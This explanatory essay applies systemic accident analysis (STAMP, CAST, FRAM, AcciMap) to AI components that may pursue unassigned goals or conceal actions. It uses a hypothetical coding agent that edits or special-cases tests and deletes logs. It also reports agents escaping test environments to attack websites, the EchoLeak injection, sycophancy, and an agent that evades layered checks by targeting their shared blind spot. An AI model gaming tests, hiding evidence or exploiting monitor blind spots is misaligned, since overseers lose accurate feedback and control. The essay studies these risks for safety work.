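# Systemic accident analysis of AI components that may have goals of their own

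## What systemic accident analysis does and what it assumes about a system's parts

Systemic accident analysis is a family of methods for explaining accidents, and for finding hazards before they do harm, by studying how a whole system is controlled, including its people, machines, procedures, companies and regulators. Investigators who use these methods focus on why the arrangements that should have prevented a loss did not, and spend little time on which part broke or who made a mistake. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists four methods that safety researchers have used widely since the turn of the century: AcciMap, FRAM, STAMP with its investigation procedure CAST, and HFACS, a scheme for classifying human error. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, the STAMP procedure for finding hazards in advance, group HFACS with the older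 techniques to which STAMP is an alternative.

Engineers and psychologists built these methods for aircraft, power stations, hospitals and similar workplaces. The parts of such systems are people, who mostly try to do their work, and machines, which have no aims of their own. Analysts have begun to apply the methods to systems with AI components, which may resemble neither. An AI component may pursue an outcome nobody assigned to it, or hide what it does from its supervisors.

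### From chains of events to control

The older way to explain an accident is as a chain of events, each following directly from the one before. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a burst tank: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure ruptures it, and fragments injure people or damage equipment. Prevention then means removing a link or putting a barrier between two links, for example by using thicker metal or putting a screen around the tank.

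*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) describes two famous linear accident models. Heinrich's domino model, from the 1930s, has five dominoes, most of them about the worker at the scene. In Reason's Swiss cheese model of 1990, the slices are safety barriers, the holes are their imperfections, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason's model is much fairer to front-line workers, because many of the holes lie in training, equipment design or management, but it still treats an accident as a linear sequence of events.

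Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), argues that this picture suited the fairly simple electromechanical systems of the past but suits today's systems badly. One reason is that engineers estimate the likelihood of a chain of events by combining estimates of how often each part fails, which makes sense only if the failures are random. Software and people do not fail randomly. A program with a wrong requirement, for example, does the wrong thing every time the circumstances arise. The picture also leaves out a weakness of barriers. Wong and Pawlicki point out that when a backup catches a mistake, people doing routine work rarely notice that the first safeguard failed, so safeguards can decay for years before an accident exposes them.

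A loss can also occur when no part has failed, which is a worse problem for the older view. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Those sensors normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The sensors, legs, engines and code all behaved as their designers had specified. Another example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the cars had to be towed off.

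STAMP, which goes back to Leveson's 2004 paper *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, treats such cases as typical. It is an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and it attributes losses to inadequate control over a system's behaviour. On this view, safety is an emergent property, which arises from the way the parts interact and can't be found by inspecting any one of them. Broken parts are still one of the things designers must control, so Leveson and Thomas describe the chain-of-events model as a subset of STAMP. They use "control" broadly, to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance policies and laws.

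### A control loop, piece by piece

Control in STAMP is a loop, which a household thermostat illustrates. The thermostat is the *controller*, the component that issues commands to keep something within safe limits. The temperature of the house is the *controlled process*, and switching the boiler on or off is the *control action*. The sensor reading is the *feedback*, the information the controller receives about the state of the process. The controller uses feedback to update its *process model*, which is what it believes about the process. In a thermostat, that belief is a stored number, perhaps 17 degrees. A rule, which Leveson and Thomas call the control algorithm, compares that number with the dial setting and produces the next command. When the controller is a person, analysts usually speak of a mental model and decision-making, but the loop is the same.

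Suppose somebody puts a lamp beneath the thermostat in January. The lamp warms the air around the sensor to 22 degrees, and the sensor reads that temperature correctly. The boiler stays off, and a pipe in the bathroom freezes and bursts. A new thermostat would not have helped, because the process model no longer matched the house and there was no other feedback to correct it.

Real systems stack many such loops. The householder controls the thermostat, a landlord sets terms for the householder, and a regulator sets terms for landlords and boiler makers. A *control structure* is a diagram of these relations, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The same component can be a controller for those below it and a controlled process for those above. The arrows represent information that can pass between components, regardless of the physical medium. Leveson and Thomas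 warn that an arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that commands are obeyed. Somebody may still fail to send a command, ignore it, or send back a report that is late or wrong.

### STPA and the four kinds of unsafe control action

STPA is the procedure for finding hazards in advance with STAMP, and Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analyst lists the losses that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to those losses under the worst conditions. In the house, water damage is a loss and an indoor temperature near freezing is a hazard.
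2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning the control actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which are accounts of the causes that could produce an unsafe control action, or that could stop a safe one from taking effect.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, all of which the heating system can illustrate.

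| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the action | The thermostat does not call for heat while the house is close to freezing |
| The controller gives the action | The thermostat calls for heat while the boiler's flue is blocked |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The thermostat calls for heat only after the pipes have frozen |
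| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The thermostat stops calling for heat before the far rooms are out of danger |

Every entry has to name a context, because engineers would never have designed in a command that was unsafe in all circumstances. Leveson and Thomas maintain that the four categories are provably complete, but this completeness covers only the ways in which an action can be unsafe. The analyst uses the loss scenarios to work out why a controller would act unsafely, and the handbook offers four general reasons: the controller physically fails, its control algorithm is inadequate, it receives an unsafe input from another controller, or its process model is wrong. For security, the analyst also asks how an adversary could have introduced the flaw or tampered with the information.

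### CAST, with an air crash as the example

CAST is the procedure for investigating a past accident with STAMP. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes it as the sister process of STPA. Both use the same type of control structure, so an organisation that has done an STPA can begin an investigation from its existing diagrams. Investigators have used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. Walsh and Schulker (2025) applied its five steps to a medical algorithm in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*.

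MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* teaches the method through the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human-factors expert, did the analysis.

The first step is to *assemble basic information*: the loss, the hazard and the events close to the accident. The crew should have taken off from runway 22 but used runway 26, which was too short for the aircraft to get safely into the air. Nelson wrote "None" under physical failures.

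In the second step, *model the control structure*, the investigator starts with the aircraft and its crew and adds controllers as needed to explain the inadequate controls already found. Nelson's diagram grew to include the airline, the control tower, the airport authority, the chart publisher Jeppesen and several offices of the Federal Aviation Administration.

Next the investigator must *analyse each component in the loss*, recording what it was responsible for, which unsafe control actions it took, what was wrong in its process model, and the context in which it acted. The tower controller, for instance, cleared the flight for takeoff while the aircraft was waiting at the wrong runway. The controller believed it had reached runway 22. The controller was also short of sleep, was handling tower and radar alone, and sat in a tower from which the ends of the two runways appear to overlap.

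The fourth step is to *identify flaws in the control structure* as a whole by looking for a pattern across the components. One clear pattern in Nelson's material is that the airport authority, the airline and the federal office responsible for airport safety all trusted the system of official notices to tell pilots that construction had changed the route to the runway. The airport had faxed the local notice to Comair, but it was not in the crew's flight papers, and the tower's recorded broadcast also left out some local notices.

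Finally, the investigator has to *create an improvement programme* with recommendations, a plan for carrying them out and a way to monitor them over the long term.

It is fair to ask whether all this work is worthwhile. In *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) taught the method to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who then applied it to two real events in small groups. The participants noted that most of their findings were absent from the official reports. However, an expert facilitator was present throughout, and Thomas is also a co-author of the STPA handbook, so the trial is better evidence that people can learn CAST than that it outperforms other methods. Wong and Pawlicki cite comparisons in healthcare in which CAST identified more causal factors than root cause analysis, the usual hospital technique,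 though practitioners found the control structure hard to draw. Identifying more factors does not necessarily make a hospital safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which examines what AI developers could learn from older disasters, raises the concern that the more detailed a STAMP analysis becomes, the more readily people will assume that a system that passes it is safe.

### AcciMap and FRAM

AcciMap is Jens Rasmussen's diagram of an accident's causes, arranged in levels from government down to physical events. The general form has six levels, which the analyst renames to suit the case. In Wong and Pawlicki's hospital version, the levels are government policy and payors; regulators and professional bodies; hospital management; departmental management; clinical processes; and equipment and surroundings. The analyst places each contributing factor on the level of the person or organisation it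 belongs to and draws arrows from causes to effects. The diagram is based on Rasmussen's observation that people and organisations under pressure to save effort and money drift towards the boundary of safe performance. Each makes choices that are sensible locally, but together they eventually cross the boundary. AcciMap is easy to combine with other methods. For example, *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* applies both AcciMap and CAST to a single road collision.

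Erik Hollnagel's FRAM models work as a set of linked functions, rather than as levels or controllers. A function is something that a person or thing does, and the analyst describes each one by up to six aspects. When a nurse gives a patient a medicine, for example, the *input* that starts the function is the prescription, and the *output* is the dose given. A *precondition* must hold beforehand, such as a check of the patient's identity. A *resource* is something the function needs or uses up, such as the drug. *Control* guides the function, as the ward's protocol does, and *time* covers limits such as the hour at which the dose is due. As *How to Build a FRAM Model* explains, the output of one function can serve as any of the other five aspects of another, so variation can spread between functions. Each function varies a little every day. Usually the variations cancel or pass unnoticed,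 but sometimes they reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls "resonance", a term from physics. Success and failure therefore have the same source, as *Introduction to FRAM* puts it, and the remedy is to damp the unwanted variation. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) advises against using the method without a grounding in the theory.

### The no-blame principle and what lies under it

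Investigators in this tradition follow a no-blame principle. They ask why an action made sense at the time and leave questions of guilt to the courts, because an inquiry tends to stop once it has found a culprit, and the conditions that produced the mistake then stay in place for the next person. The MIT course material also warns against hindsight bias, the habit of judging a decision by an outcome that the decision-maker could not see. To counter it, the material advises, "Assume nobody comes to work to do a bad job."

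The crew of Flight 5191 did not check their compass heading against the runway, and they broke the rule against idle talk in the cockpit with a 40-second conversation. Listing these errors explains very little. Asking why the crew's actions made sense to them turns up other facts. It was dark, the two runways looked much alike from where they sat, and their airport chart did not show the altered route. They had concluded that lights were out all over the airport, so an unlit runway did not alarm them. Comair had no set procedure for confirming the heading. It was also in bankruptcy and demanding large wage cuts from its pilots. The pilots often talked about this, which in Nelson's analysis was the reason for the conversation in the cockpit.

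The same question appears in practical manuals such as HPOG's *Investigation Toolkit*, which tells investigators to take the perspective of the people involved and ask why their behaviour made sense. Blame still matters, because insurers and judges need to know who did what. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what happens in systems of several AI agents, with the same record used for both a blame-free analysis and a separate account for liability.

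The question rests on an assumption with two parts. The first is that people mostly try to do their work. Investigators adopt this as a working assumption, without having to believe it of every individual, because it keeps them looking for conditions they can change. It works as well as it does because investigators know from experience what it is like to be tired, hurried or misled by a map.

The other half is that machines have no aims of their own, which is so obvious for most machinery that the methods hardly state it. Leveson opens *Engineering a Safer World* with an epigraph that mocks the pretence that technology has a will people can blame for everything. Leveson and Thomas say that every control action serves a goal, but in their examples a machine's goal is the task it was assigned. An aircraft's automatic brake has the narrow job of braking when the aircraft lands, the crew has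 the wider job of landing well, and air traffic control looks after the whole airspace. If the brake does something else, the handbook has the analyst look for a broken part, a bad rule, a false process model, a bad command or a hostile outsider, but not for a brake pursuing a different goal.

### Possible goals and concealment

An analyst describing a component that may break this assumption needs two terms that can be used without first determining what goes on inside it.

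A *possible goal* is a tendency to keep bringing about an outcome when circumstances change or a route is blocked, whether or not anything like conscious intention is involved. By this definition even a thermostat has a minimal goal, since it holds the house at 20 degrees in both warm and cold weather. This causes no problem for systemic accident methods, because the householder chose the temperature and the thermostat has only one way of reaching it. The methods run into difficulty when a component has many ways to reach an outcome that nobody assigned.

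A component's behaviour is *concealment* if it keeps true information about the component's state or actions from its controllers and serves an outcome the component pursues. The thermostat above the lamp gave a false reading of the house's temperature, but this was not concealment because the false reading served no outcome the thermostat pursued.

A company might give an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, the job of repairing a program until it passes a set of tests. One test proves too hard, so the agent edits the test. The company locks the test file, and the agent then writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Because the agent changed its method but still got the tests to pass, the analyst has grounds to record a possible goal of passing the tests rather than repairing the program. One episode is weak evidence, and the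 agent may simply have misread its instructions. The agent might also delete the log entries that show the edit. This is concealment if the deletion helps the tests to go on passing unchallenged, but not if the agent was clearing old files to free disk space, even though the company loses the same feedback in both cases.

The half of the assumption that concerns people, that "nobody comes to work to do a bad job", does not fit such a component. People have colleagues, reputations and usually a conscience, but the assumption gives no reason to expect good faith from a trained model. Investigators also cannot easily see the situation from the model's point of view. The context that would explain its action is largely in its training and its records, most of which the developer holds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers have the fullest access for diagnosing their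 systems but poor incentives to share some of what they find.

The assumptions about machines fit no better. Engineers wrote down what the automatic brake should do, and an investigator can compare its behaviour with that document. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that older software follows a written procedure, whereas developers often specify AI systems inductively, by training them on examples. It leaves open whether STAMP's tools must change as a result. A trained component can therefore acquire a tendency that investigators will not find in its requirements. Analysts disagree about whether they need to determine a component's intent at all. A more immediate difficulty, which they can hardly avoid, is that such a component may be both the thing under investigation and the main source of feedback about itself.

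## What the first CAST studies of AI incidents found and left out

Early users of CAST on AI incidents did not face that difficulty. Walsh and Schulker, of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, presented their study as slides in 2025. They sorted 100 AI incidents by losses and hazards, then took one incident through the five steps of CAST. The AI system in that incident pursued the objective its engineers had given it and hid nothing.

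### A hundred incidents

The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI systems in use, modelled on similar databases in aviation and computer security. Researchers had labelled a subset of its records using a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They marked whether AI played a meaningful role, and whether a specific person or thing suffered a tangible harm (injury, loss or damage) or had a near miss (such a harm was imminent). Walsh and Schulker concentrated on AI incidents that involved a tangible harm or a near miss.

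The first CAST studies of AI incidents found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Deaths, injuries and property damage were the most common losses. These came mainly from AI systems that move about, though medical decision aids also contributed. The moving systems often failed to keep a minimum distance from something else. People also lost their freedom, or income and benefits they were due. Most of those cases involved systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, and the usual hazard was that the system imposed a penalty or withheld a benefit.

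None of the losses or hazards was specific to AI, since a human driver can also get too close and a clerk can also withhold a benefit. Analysts can therefore start with the lists that other industries already use. But this overlap is weak evidence that AI incidents have similar causes to other accidents, because a death counts as a loss whatever caused it. Walsh and Schulker suggest that the unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and remedies may be specific to AI, but they counted only losses and hazards, and examined causes in a single case.

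### Incident 124

Incident 124 in the database concerns an algorithm that a health system used to choose patients for a "high-risk care management" programme, which gave early treatment to people with complex medical needs. Places were limited because the programme was expensive.

Under basic information, Walsh and Schulker recorded the loss as death or injury and the hazard as a failure to enrol high-risk patients. Developers had trained the algorithm on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals used it to give every patient a risk score. The system automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

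The cause was that some groups use fewer essential medical services than their health requires, so their claims make them look healthier than they are. A patient who sees a doctor every month might run up large claims and score above the 97th percentile, while another with the same illnesses who hardly ever goes might score at the 50th. That is too low even for a referral, so no doctor would evaluate the second patient for the programme. Doctors could correct the algorithm's mistakes only among patients it had already placed in the top 45%.

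The control structure has five components. Administrators approve or deny the use of the algorithm, and machine-learning engineers train it on the historic claims. The algorithm enrols patients, releases them or refers them to doctors, who can also enrol and release them. Clinical data about the patients returns up the structure as feedback. Walsh and Schulker drew the boundary around the healthcare system and left out insurers and regulators, whereas the CAST of Flight 5191 extended up to several federal offices.

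For each component they then recorded a responsibility, a role in the loss and the reasons behind it.

| Component | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | The model was a black box, and they had no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| Engineers | Create a model that distributes resources effectively | Chose the stand-in | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and had no feedback on how well the model worked in use |
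| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of these patients | The model made assignments automatically, and the doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias in their own assignments |
| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of these patients | It was predicting future claims rather than future needs |

The fourth step, finding flaws in the structure as a whole, revealed three. First, the algorithm had a great deal of authority over decisions. Second, doctors, administrators and engineers had no feedback about how it performed in practice, though a count of enrolled patients' active chronic conditions could have provided some. Third, the groups failed to communicate. Administrators and doctors did not know how the algorithm calculated its scores, and the engineers lacked the administrators' and doctors'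 social and medical knowledge.

Walsh and Schulker ended with four recommendations:

1. Include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm.
2. Train the model to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish the results of the algorithm's decisions, with patients' identities removed.
4. Explore other divisions of work between people and the model, which could advise doctors or audit their decisions.

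The analysis is much more useful than a verdict that the algorithm was biased. An engineer looking for a fault in the algorithm would probably have found and fixed the bad training target, but the hospital would still have had no way to notice the next one. CAST also showed the limits of human review. The doctors were supposed to judge independently, but they trusted the scores and shared some of the bias.

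Two of the explanations needed further questions. According to the table, the engineers had no better measure of medical need, yet Walsh and Schulker name one in their second recommendation. Perhaps the engineers could not get the clinical records, or nobody told them the records would help. CAST is meant to find out which, because the remedies differ. The fourth recommendation has a similar problem. Walsh and Schulker say giving doctors more of the decision would work only if doctors did not have the same bias, but they had already recorded that the doctors did. Using the model to audit doctors looks more promising, if engineers correct its target first.

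### A component with a known objective

The study explains the algorithm's behaviour in a single line about its training target. One line is enough for this system because the target, though poor, was the one the engineers had deliberately assigned, and anyone could compare it with the purpose of the programme.

The algorithm also didn't have many ways to reach an outcome. If the hospital had changed the referral threshold or switched off automatic enrolment, the algorithm would have kept producing the same scores. A coding agent that keeps finding new ways to pass its tests is harder to explain. "It was trying to pass the tests" is also a short explanation, but it leaves open how the agent acquired that tendency, whether it had misread its instructions, and whether it would behave the same way in another job.

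Incident 124 was also easy to investigate because the evidence of harm came from patients' medical conditions, which the algorithm could not alter. Feedback was missing only because nobody had collected it, so the third recommendation, to collect and publish results, is sensible. It would work poorly for an agent that can delete entries from its own log, because publishing more of that log would not give supervisors an independent check.

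The way the 100 cases were chosen made such a component unlikely to appear among them. The database catalogues harm from systems in real use, and the CSET label counts a near miss only if a specific person or thing was in imminent danger. When a developer catches a model misleading its supervisors in a laboratory test, usually nobody is about to be hurt, so the episode would fall outside the sample even though it may be a valuable warning. The study therefore does not show how often AI systems conceal things, or how well CAST would work on one that did.

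### Agent incidents in 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a CAST or AcciMap analysis of an incident involving an AI agent. The closest work analyses possible future accidents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA, FRAM and STECA to coding agents that an AI company uses in its own development work. The company is a generic one, reconstructed from public documents. According to Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, one unsafe control action the paper identifies is the safety team ordering an agent's shutdown only after the agent has produced dangerous output.

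The researchers applied each method as far as public information allowed. Wherever information was missing, they asked for it to be disclosed, for example how much agent activity the company's monitoring covers, or how long staff take to intervene after an alert. According to Papernotes, they want companies to publish aggregate figures and give designated auditors the full operational data in confidence. This is a good use of an incomplete analysis, but it cannot explain why a particular agent acted as it did.

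The company PocketOS lost a database to an AI agent in April 2026, and the incident would make a good subject for CAST. In *9 seconds*, the blogger mhsu2112 recounts how quickly people online assigned blame. Some blamed the chief executive, while others blamed Railway, which provided the infrastructure, Cursor, whose software ran the agent, or Anthropic, which made the model. An investigator using CAST would put all four in one control structure and ask what each had believed about the others' safeguards. The investigator would need records from four organisations to do this.

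The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, so there are many cases to investigate. The first on the list concerns an internal AI agent at Meta whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees. The entry's title contains both "Reportedly" and "Allegedly", because such databases rely largely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

### What public records lack

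An investigator using CAST on an agent incident would need both technical and organisational context, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) call them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Technical context covers how users interacted with the system, what agents did, and how their tasks or permissions changed. Organisational context covers design changes after release, documented safeguards, oversight arrangements, and how staff approve or escalate decisions. The investigator would need the first to explain what the AI component did and the second to explain what the people and departments above it did.

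Public databases contain little of either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* finds that they lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools an agent used. Each gap affects a different part of the analysis:

- **Logs.** A log of inputs, outputs and tool calls lets the investigator reconstruct the control actions and the feedback. A news report usually gives only the outcome.
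- **Instructions.** Developers give a model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and users add their own. Without both sets, an investigator can't tell whether an agent disobeyed or did what someone told it to do.
- **Model version.** Developers update models often, and the current version may behave differently from the one in the incident. Change logs help to show whether a recent update introduced the problem.
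- **Re-runs.** To reconstruct an incident, investigators need the same model version, settings and surrounding software. This can require access to the developer's premises or a special connection to the model.

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that let attackers obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public notices describe what happened but, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, leave two explanations open. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator could record either as the reason for Copilot's behavior, and the two would probably lead to different recommendations.

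Even when the evidence exists, it may not last. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The racial disparity in Incident 124 was found only in a retrospective analysis, and if an agent incident took as long to find, its logs could easily have been deleted by then. Short retention helps protect the private information in logs, but Sidhu and colleagues accept that collecting less of it makes incidents harder to trace.

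Access to the records does not guarantee an answer either. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had all the records but could only suggest that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

Better reporting forms would help somewhat. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose requires the model's name and version, and has reporters mark many of their answers as known, estimated or unknown. Reporters are also instructed to describe what the system did without explaining why, which is useful when the component's intent is in dispute. They give suspected causes separately by ticking boxes such as "data issue", "model issue" or "user behaviour". No box covers a component that pursued an outcome nobody assigned it or concealed something, so a reporter who suspected either would have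 to tick "model issue" and explain in the free text.

The lack of near-miss reporting is probably more serious. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. If a component successfully conceals its actions, neither people nor monitors will report them until other evidence reveals them.

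Some researchers have proposed stronger arrangements. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), presented at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, suggested a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Turri works at the same institute as Walsh and Schulker. *AUDITA* presents its certified records as a successor to the "ethical black box", an earlier proposal to fit robots with flight recorders.

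### Reporting duties in California and New York

Two American states have gone part of the way by law. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to report "critical safety incidents". New York adopted California's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues set out in full. It covers four kinds of event:

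1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception of the developer is the only one of these that does not require actual harm, and it comes close to the kind of concealment systemic analysts would need to record. It counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the law limits "catastrophic risk" to incidents that kill at least 50 people, cause losses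 above $1 billion through theft or damage, or involve a chemical or biological weapon. Much of what a CAST investigator would want to study falls short of that. The wording would also seem to exclude the UK AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026, because the model under test used fake accounts to pressure an outside software maintainer rather than its developer.

The deception clause is also circular. To know that it must report, a developer has to judge that a model was deceptive and that the deception served to defeat monitoring, which is often what an investigation would be meant to establish. New York handles this somewhat better. California's reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows only 72 hours, but that period can begin once the developer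 knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer in New York therefore cannot wait for certainty about the model's intent. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Both laws specify the same four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. The last item is useful because incidents inside AI companies rarely reach public databases. Neither reporting section mentions logs, model versions, instructions or re-runs. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

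Outside analysts will see even less, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Large developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In New York, they must do so every three months unless they agree on another schedule with the state. These summaries are also confidential, but they could help an official investigator understand what a company's managers believed before an incident.

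According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and to provide a root cause analysis. In 2025 the EU had not yet explained how developers should do this analysis or what information to use.

The limits of the Californian definition became a political issue in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI case, which Scott Wiener, the bill's author, regards as a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom then asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and require external safety evaluators at AI companies.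 *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported on 18 November that the state had published its recommendations, which include continuing oversight of developers.

The evaluators may be more useful to a CAST investigator than the wider definition, which would bring in more incidents but only the same four items of information about each. An evaluator working inside a company could ask for the logs before the company deletes them and re-run the model while that version still exists.

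## Deciding whether a component's intent changes the analysis

An investigator with complete logs and a working copy of the model may still be unable to tell whether the model deliberately misled its supervisors or made a mistake. It makes sense to ask first whether the answer would change what anybody does next. Safety and security engineers have long argued over this question about hackers, saboteurs and terrorists, and most of their arguments also apply to AI components.

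### The case that intent matters little

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. It begins with the system structure that would let a threat cause a loss, whereas security analysts often begin with the threat itself, asking who might attack, with what skills and by what route.

William Young and Nancy Leveson argued in 2014 that safety and security differ mainly in the intent of whoever produced the loss. Safety experts try to prevent losses from the unintended acts of well-meaning people, while security experts try to prevent losses from the deliberate acts of hostile ones. Investigators may never be able to determine intent, but this may not matter if analysts put most of their effort into preventing the loss regardless of intent. Young and Leveson don't say that analysts should ignore intent, but they argue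 that a company has little control over who attacks it and a great deal over its own design, and that closing a weakness also stops people the analysts never thought of, including insiders.

In STPA-Sec, analysts therefore carry out the first three steps as they would in ordinary STPA. They add deliberate acts only in the last step, when they write the loss scenarios.

Their main example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In their account, the automated controller issued a command to speed up the centrifuges when they were already at their maximum, because false feedback indicated that they were spinning more slowly than they were. In STAMP's terms, the feedback had made the controller's process model wrong. A broken sensor could have caused the same error in the model, leading to the same command and the same damage.

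Leveson (2020) restated the position more bluntly in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, writing that intentionality "simply adds some additional causal scenarios" to the analysis. The most effective protections for the centrifuges are also the same whether or not the damage is intentional. Leveson suggests a mechanical limiter that prevents excessive speed, or an analogue speed gauge.

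Leveson's longer example is an automatic brake that does nothing on landing because its control unit believes the aircraft is still in the air. A safety analyst lists the reasons the unit might not have received the touchdown signal, such as wheels sliding on a wet runway, a failed sensor, or a delay while the software filters the reading. To cover security, the analyst adds a few lines to the same list. An adversary might fake the wheel-speed reading, block it, or cut power to the sensor.

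The approach works well for many problems with AI components. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found several ways a company could lose control of its coding agents even if the agents had no strategy. For example, a single policy function sets the agent's permissions, the rules for human review and the thresholds for alerts. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and leave the review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they loosen every safeguard until the same problem can pass through all of them. A company could fix much of this without knowing whether any agent had a goal of its own.

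Leveson reports that in about a hundred comparisons, some of them by companies on their own systems, the system-theoretic approach proved better than traditional ones. This is a good reason to start with the system's weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence that analysts can leave intent until later. A method can outperform older techniques and still miss something that analysts would have found by considering intent earlier.

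Some security researchers reject the order altogether. *Schneider on Security* calls deciding on the threats "the first (not last) step" in building a secure system, because designers who start with the defences may defend against the wrong adversary. In the same book as Leveson's chapter, Blokland and Reniers argue that conflicting objectives change the nature of the uncertainty. Safety engineers can learn from statistics because accidents repeat themselves, but opponents keep inventing new tactics, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones.

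*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses the cryptographic protocols that computers use to identify each other. These may involve only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely find flaws in well-known protocols years after publication. They are hard to get right because an opponent can alter the messages at will. The designer in effect has to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". A broken sensor also gives wrong answers, but not at moments chosen to cause trouble.

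### How much three checks are worth

A simple calculation shows how the timing matters. Suppose a company puts every code change by an AI agent through three checks: an automated scan, a review by a second AI model, and a human review. Each check misses 10% of faulty changes. The share of faulty changes that gets past all three depends on what the analyst assumes.

| Assumption about the checks | Assumption about the agent | Faulty changes that pass all three |
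|---|---|---|
| They miss changes independently | Its faults occur at random | 1 in 1,000 |
| They have the same blind spot | Its faults occur at random | Up to 1 in 10 |
| They have the same blind spot | It recognises the blind spot and acts only there | Almost all |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. This is correct only if the checks miss changes independently, so that a faulty change that gets past the scan is no more likely than any other faulty change to get past the reviewer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) does a similar calculation for AI safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 100. Stacking enough of them reduces the chance that they all fail to 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent.

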